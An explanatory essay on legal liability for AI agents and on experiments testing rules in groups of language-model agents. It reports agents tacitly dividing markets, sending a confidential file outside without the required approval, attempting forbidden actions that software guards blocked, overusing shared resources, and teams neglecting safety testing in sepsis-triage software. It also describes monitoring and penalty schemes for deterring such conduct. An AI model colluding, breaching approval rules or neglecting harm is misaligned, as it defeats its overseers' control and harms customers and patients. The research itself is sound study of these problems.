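Existing law mostly treats an agent as a tool of whoever uses it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

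The rules on mistakes are less complete. The same US act lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with someone else's program, if the program gave no chance to correct it. It has no such rule for a person whose own agent misinterprets an instruction. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a model law in 2024 that partly fills this gap. Under the model law, the other party can't rely on an automated action if it knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected that action. The model law applies only in countries that enact it.

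Since January 2026, California has barred anyone sued over harm outside a contract from arguing that an AI system they developed, modified or used caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, the difficulty Hadfield and Koh describe. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as those from an agent's bad purchase. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

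Rules on identification are strictest in finance. EU law requires stock exchanges to be able to identify the algorithm behind each automated order and the person who initiated it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but doesn't require them to ensure people know whom it is acting for. California's law on the most powerful models, SB 53, requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade their control. Arbel and colleagues point out that the law doesn't settle how to attribute such an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

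US states differ on the legal status of AI. Utah and Idaho forbid legal personhood for AI systems, while Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software helps to govern. Some legal scholars argue that ordinary company law already lets a program control a company in practice.

The largest gap concerns agents that deal with strangers across borders. Ruan, who proposes his own governance scheme, argues that the main official frameworks do not give open networks of agents workable institutions, partly because some of their provisions are written for a single jurisdiction or a fixed human principal. None of the laws described here requires every agent on the open internet to carry an identifier or have money set aside for its victims. Someone harmed by an agent may therefore have a good legal claim against its user but no way to find out who the user is.

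## Which rules have held in experiments with groups of AI agents

In a laboratory, the researcher registers every agent, knows who is behind it, records its every action and can collect any fine. Experiments therefore show which rules agents follow when somebody can enforce them, and whether any rule holds without enforcement.

### Laws for software before language models

Computer scientists were already writing laws for software agents in the early 1990s. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) imagined a building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. No single programmer could plan for every encounter, and robots that negotiated at every step would get little done. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore proposed social laws, which all programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right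 of its path, the robots avoid head-on collisions without negotiating.

Two traffic laws have been designed for robots on a grid. The first, for robots that cannot sense one another, sends them all along one winding route through every point. The robots never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid a robot may need almost 10,000 steps to reach an adjacent point. The second, for robots that can sense others one step away, creates one-way streets and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrived first, so robots can take routes close to the shortest.

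Both guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when agents have different designers, obeying some laws may be irrational. In the driving game, each driver has reason to keep right when the others do, but a fishing limit needs enforcement because each boat gains by exceeding it.

Later researchers built electronic institutions, which are programs that fix agents' roles and the messages each role may send at each stage. An auction run this way does not accept a bid after closing time. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and distinguishes making a breach impossible, punishing it, and revising the rule when results are bad. For example, a fishery could fit boats with winches that stop at the quota, fine boats that exceed it, or hold a yearly meeting to reset it. The winch works without a judge,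 but it stops only what its designer foresaw. Fines can cover more kinds of conduct if somebody notices the breach, which is difficult in an open system where nobody sees everything. How well a meeting revises the quota depends on the people who may vote at it.

Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, turned six of Ostrom's eight principles for governing a commons into rules that a computer can execute. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. Pitt and colleagues conclude that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. That is a strong claim to base on simulated agents whose behaviour the researchers chose, because agents that look for gaps in the rules might behave differently.

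### How agents learn to divide a market

Some rules have to prevent cooperation. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that pricing programs that use Q-learning can settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. In 2024 Lin and colleagues tested language models in a similar market, where firms choose quantities instead of prices.

Two firms can each make two goods. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good on sale. One firm makes the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. At the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round.

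Now suppose each firm makes only its cheaper good. Its best quantity is 60, the price rises to 70 and each firm earns 1,800. A firm that breaks this arrangement by also making 20 units of its rival's good earns 2,000 in that round. If the rival responds by competing for ever after, dividing the market pays as long as

δ ≥ (2,000 − 1,800)/(2,000 − 1,444) ≈ 0.36,

where δ is again the weight a firm gives to the next round. The prospect of future dealings, which can keep two traders honest, can therefore also keep two firms from competing.

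The agents in Lin and colleagues' experiment could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices and quantities and kept notes. In all ten reported runs with these costs, each firm took over the market for the good it could make more cheaply. However, the firms often made about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. At those quantities, the price is 57.5, below the competitive equilibrium price, and each firm earns about 1,438. Agents can therefore divide a market without making customers pay more.

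### Fines compared with a written prohibition

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used the same kind of market to compare three sets of rules, with 90 runs for each. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings. In the first condition, firms had no rule against collusion. In the second, their instructions prohibited it. In the third, one program checked the firms' output every round and another imposed penalties. The penalties began with a warning, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and ended with a five-round suspension. Firms that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced their penalties.

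Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without a rule, 44.4% with a written prohibition, and 5.6% with monitoring and penalties. The difference between the first two figures could be due to chance, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more under the prohibition. Penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings.

According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, for a penalty to deter collusion, the chance of being penalised times the size of the penalty must be at least the gain from colluding. In their worked example, the gain is 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 a round. A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, so the monitor must catch about 56% of offences for the fine to deter. With a fine of 75%, the required catch rate falls to about 26%.

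The programs took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents did not simply learn the rule and comply. The programs also told the firms every round what they were monitoring and how to recover, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of clearer and more frequent information.

A further weakness is that the score measures how firms divide the goods, not what customers pay. A run counts as severe if a firm devotes more than about 84% of its output to one good, compared with 64% at the equilibrium. Without a rule, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, or 27.6 rounds of equilibrium profit. The agents could look back over 30 rounds, and if runs lasted at least that long, the supposedly colluding firms earned less than competing firms would have. The experiment is good evidence that penalties change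 what agents do, but weak evidence that the penalties protected customers.

### When a written rule was enough

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the opposite result for written rules. In this experiment, the first from a research programme called POLIS, an agent planned work on its organisation's confidential file. It could use a specialist inside the organisation or a more valuable one outside, but sending the file outside required approval. The outside route was worth 10, and the simplest inside route was worth between 2 and 10, depending on the episode. Each condition had 384 episodes.

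| Rule | Episodes with a breach | Tasks completed without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 46 | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 27 | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 93.5% |
| Software guard that relies on a local record | 22 | 93.2% |
| Software guard that relies on the original permission | 0 | 95.6% |

Two conditions had no breaches. With the detailed rule, no agent tried a forbidden action. With the better guard, agents tried in 51 episodes, but the software stopped them every time, and in 44 of those episodes the agent then finished the job by a permitted route. The other guard shows that software can reliably prevent breaches only if it relies on the right record.

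There were no breaches in 384 episodes, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would mean 10,000 breaches in a million such tasks.

Agents lost little by obeying here, which probably explains part of the contrast with the market experiment. An agent that asked for approval earned 9 instead of 10, whereas a firm in the worked example gives up about 20% of its profit by competing. Repetition matters too. The firms had many rounds to find an arrangement that suited both, while an episode here lasted at most six actions and only one language model acted in it, so it had no rival to adapt to.

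The file rule was also easier to apply, because it covered a single act and included an alternative. A ban on dividing a market covers a pattern that two firms create together, and a firm that makes what it can make most cheaply may not realize it is doing anything wrong. The POLIS results show how much wording matters, since there were 27 breaches under the short rule and none under the detailed one. But the two experiments also used different models, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

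### Sharing a resource

Ostrom's participants kept promises that nobody could enforce, but experiments with AI agents that share a resource suggest that agents need more structure. In the most recent experiments, from October 2026, Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that share computing budgets and calendars. Teams with a lead agent that ranked jobs by value did better than a single coordinator serving everyone when four or eight users shared a computing budget, but not when 16 did. In a queue for software changes, Claude Opus 5 agents needed no lead once they all knew the manager's order of priority.

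Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents make their own laws while fishing in a lake for up to 12 rounds. Agents proposed laws as short programs, a checker tested them, and any law that won a majority took effect automatically. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive, or 35 for the group. Whatever they left in the lake doubled, up to its capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents can take 35 and the remaining 65 grow back to 100. With a capacity of 56, taking 35 leaves 21, which grow to only 42. Taking 35 again leaves 7, which grow to 14, too few to feed everyone in the third round.

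When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with self-government lasted all 12 rounds without starvation, compared with 52.5% of groups without it. This difference could be due to chance, because Rehm made six such comparisons. When capacity fell to 56, the share was 2.5% with laws and 0% without them.

In the scarce lake, a group had to live on savings or lose members. Agents often proposed laws that removed a named member but almost never passed them. When Rehm put one such law to the agents again, they voted for it 8% of the time if a preview named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time if the removal would happen later. Ballot design can therefore influence which laws a group of agents adopts. Starting the group with 100 units in a common treasury raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%, and all five members stayed in 10 of the 11 successful runs.

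The POLIS programme's own test of a commons, from August 2026, shows that a harmless-looking rule can change what agents ask for. Four agents requested shares of 100 units of computing power, and the system cut any request above 30 to 30. Agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise everyone's welfare asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 requests when they did not know the limit, and in 16 of 256 when they did. Adding a sentence that told them to request only what they needed reduced the number of such requests to zero.

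*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) had four copies of the same model manage households that shared an electricity reserve. Each agent had to keep its own household supplied, and nobody told it to preserve the reserve. The agents overused the reserve, which the study describes as a coordination failure that defeated their own aims. Training models to show restraint would not necessarily solve the problem. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents that respect a shared resource will soon lose out to agents that take more, and concludes that limits must come from a framework that binds all agents.

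In 2025 a researcher named Dante repeated Ostrom's laboratory experiment with five language-model agents. According to *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), the agents reached full efficiency when they could make agreements and fine one another but, unlike Ostrom's participants, failed when they could only talk. Agents may therefore need penalties to keep their promises, even if they can write convincing ones.

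Letting agents punish one another has its own risks. *In Search of Machine Normativity* describes a game in which 12 agents decided how much to give one another and could give up resources to punish others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and earned somewhat more, while Gemini agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment, agents were told to be bold and vengeful, and two of ten runs ended with almost all of them cheating and those who tried to stop it being punished. Such outcomes follow largely from the payoffs that experimenters choose, according to the paper.

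### When every agent leaves safety to another

A rule can also fail because nobody regards it as their job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the classic example is a crowd in which no bystander helps because others are present. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for it in teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model and working towards the same goals.

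One task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, would bring the average cost to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

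With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, software written by teams caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than software written by a single agent. The gap was about five points or less for the two least capable models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing the same model as a single agent, or by testing a team on a different task.

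Teams were less likely to test the finished software or notice harm. When they noticed it, they were less likely to fix it, often because the problem was outside the part they had been given. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but they explained the results of the second task less well.

Group chats, mutual reviews and instructions telling every programmer to take responsibility for safety did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average, but the effect varied across models. Combining a lead with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy and raised the share by 32 points. The specification seems to have made agents more cautious, though it did not make them test more often.

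The score doesn't penalize unnecessary treatment, so software that treated every patient would score perfectly. Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Anthropic's models. Still, the finding fits the computing-budget experiment, where a team improved once one agent had the job of setting priorities.

### Without a trusted rule-keeper

Most of these groups were tiny. Paliskara and colleagues ran the largest, a simulated clinic with up to 52 agents. Ruan and Zhang planned tests with 50 to 1,000 agents that write binding contracts on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls, but they published the design before they had results. Groups of 1,000 agents have agreed on conventions in other experiments, but no agent in those experiments gained by departing from the convention.

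The lack of a rule-keeper is a bigger obstacle than the small numbers. In the market experiment, the monitor saw all output, knew which firm had produced it and took fines directly from profits. No firm could leave and return under a new name. If a monitor notices only half of all offences and can trace the principal in one in ten of those, the chance of a penalty is 5%. A penalty must then be at least 356/0.05 ≈ 7,100 to deter, or about four rounds of a colluding firm's profit. It would do little to deter an operator that keeps less than that in its agent's account.

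Ruan and Zhang's design assumes conditions that an open system would have to supply: a complete record of actions, models that their suppliers haven't tampered with, and enough competent human judges acting in good faith. It also assumes that the agents that register members and write up the laws are trustworthy. With the default settings, its monthly income of $51,000 would cover about half of its $98,700 in payments, so somebody would have to adjust the fees or the payments. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues add in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* that participants could use fake identities, manipulate reputations or capture the regulator.

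The results carry over best to places that already have an owner or a regulator. A hospital can name a safety lead, and a stock exchange can monitor and fine its members. Nobody has that authority over all the agents on the open internet.

Written rules could apply more widely, because they are part of an agent's own instructions and because the detailed rule in the POLIS experiment worked without police. But the principal writes those instructions and has a reason to leave out a rule if it would profit from the agent breaking it. When the POLIS agents had no stated rule and the simplest permitted route had the lowest payoff, they sent the file where it should not go in 21% of episodes.
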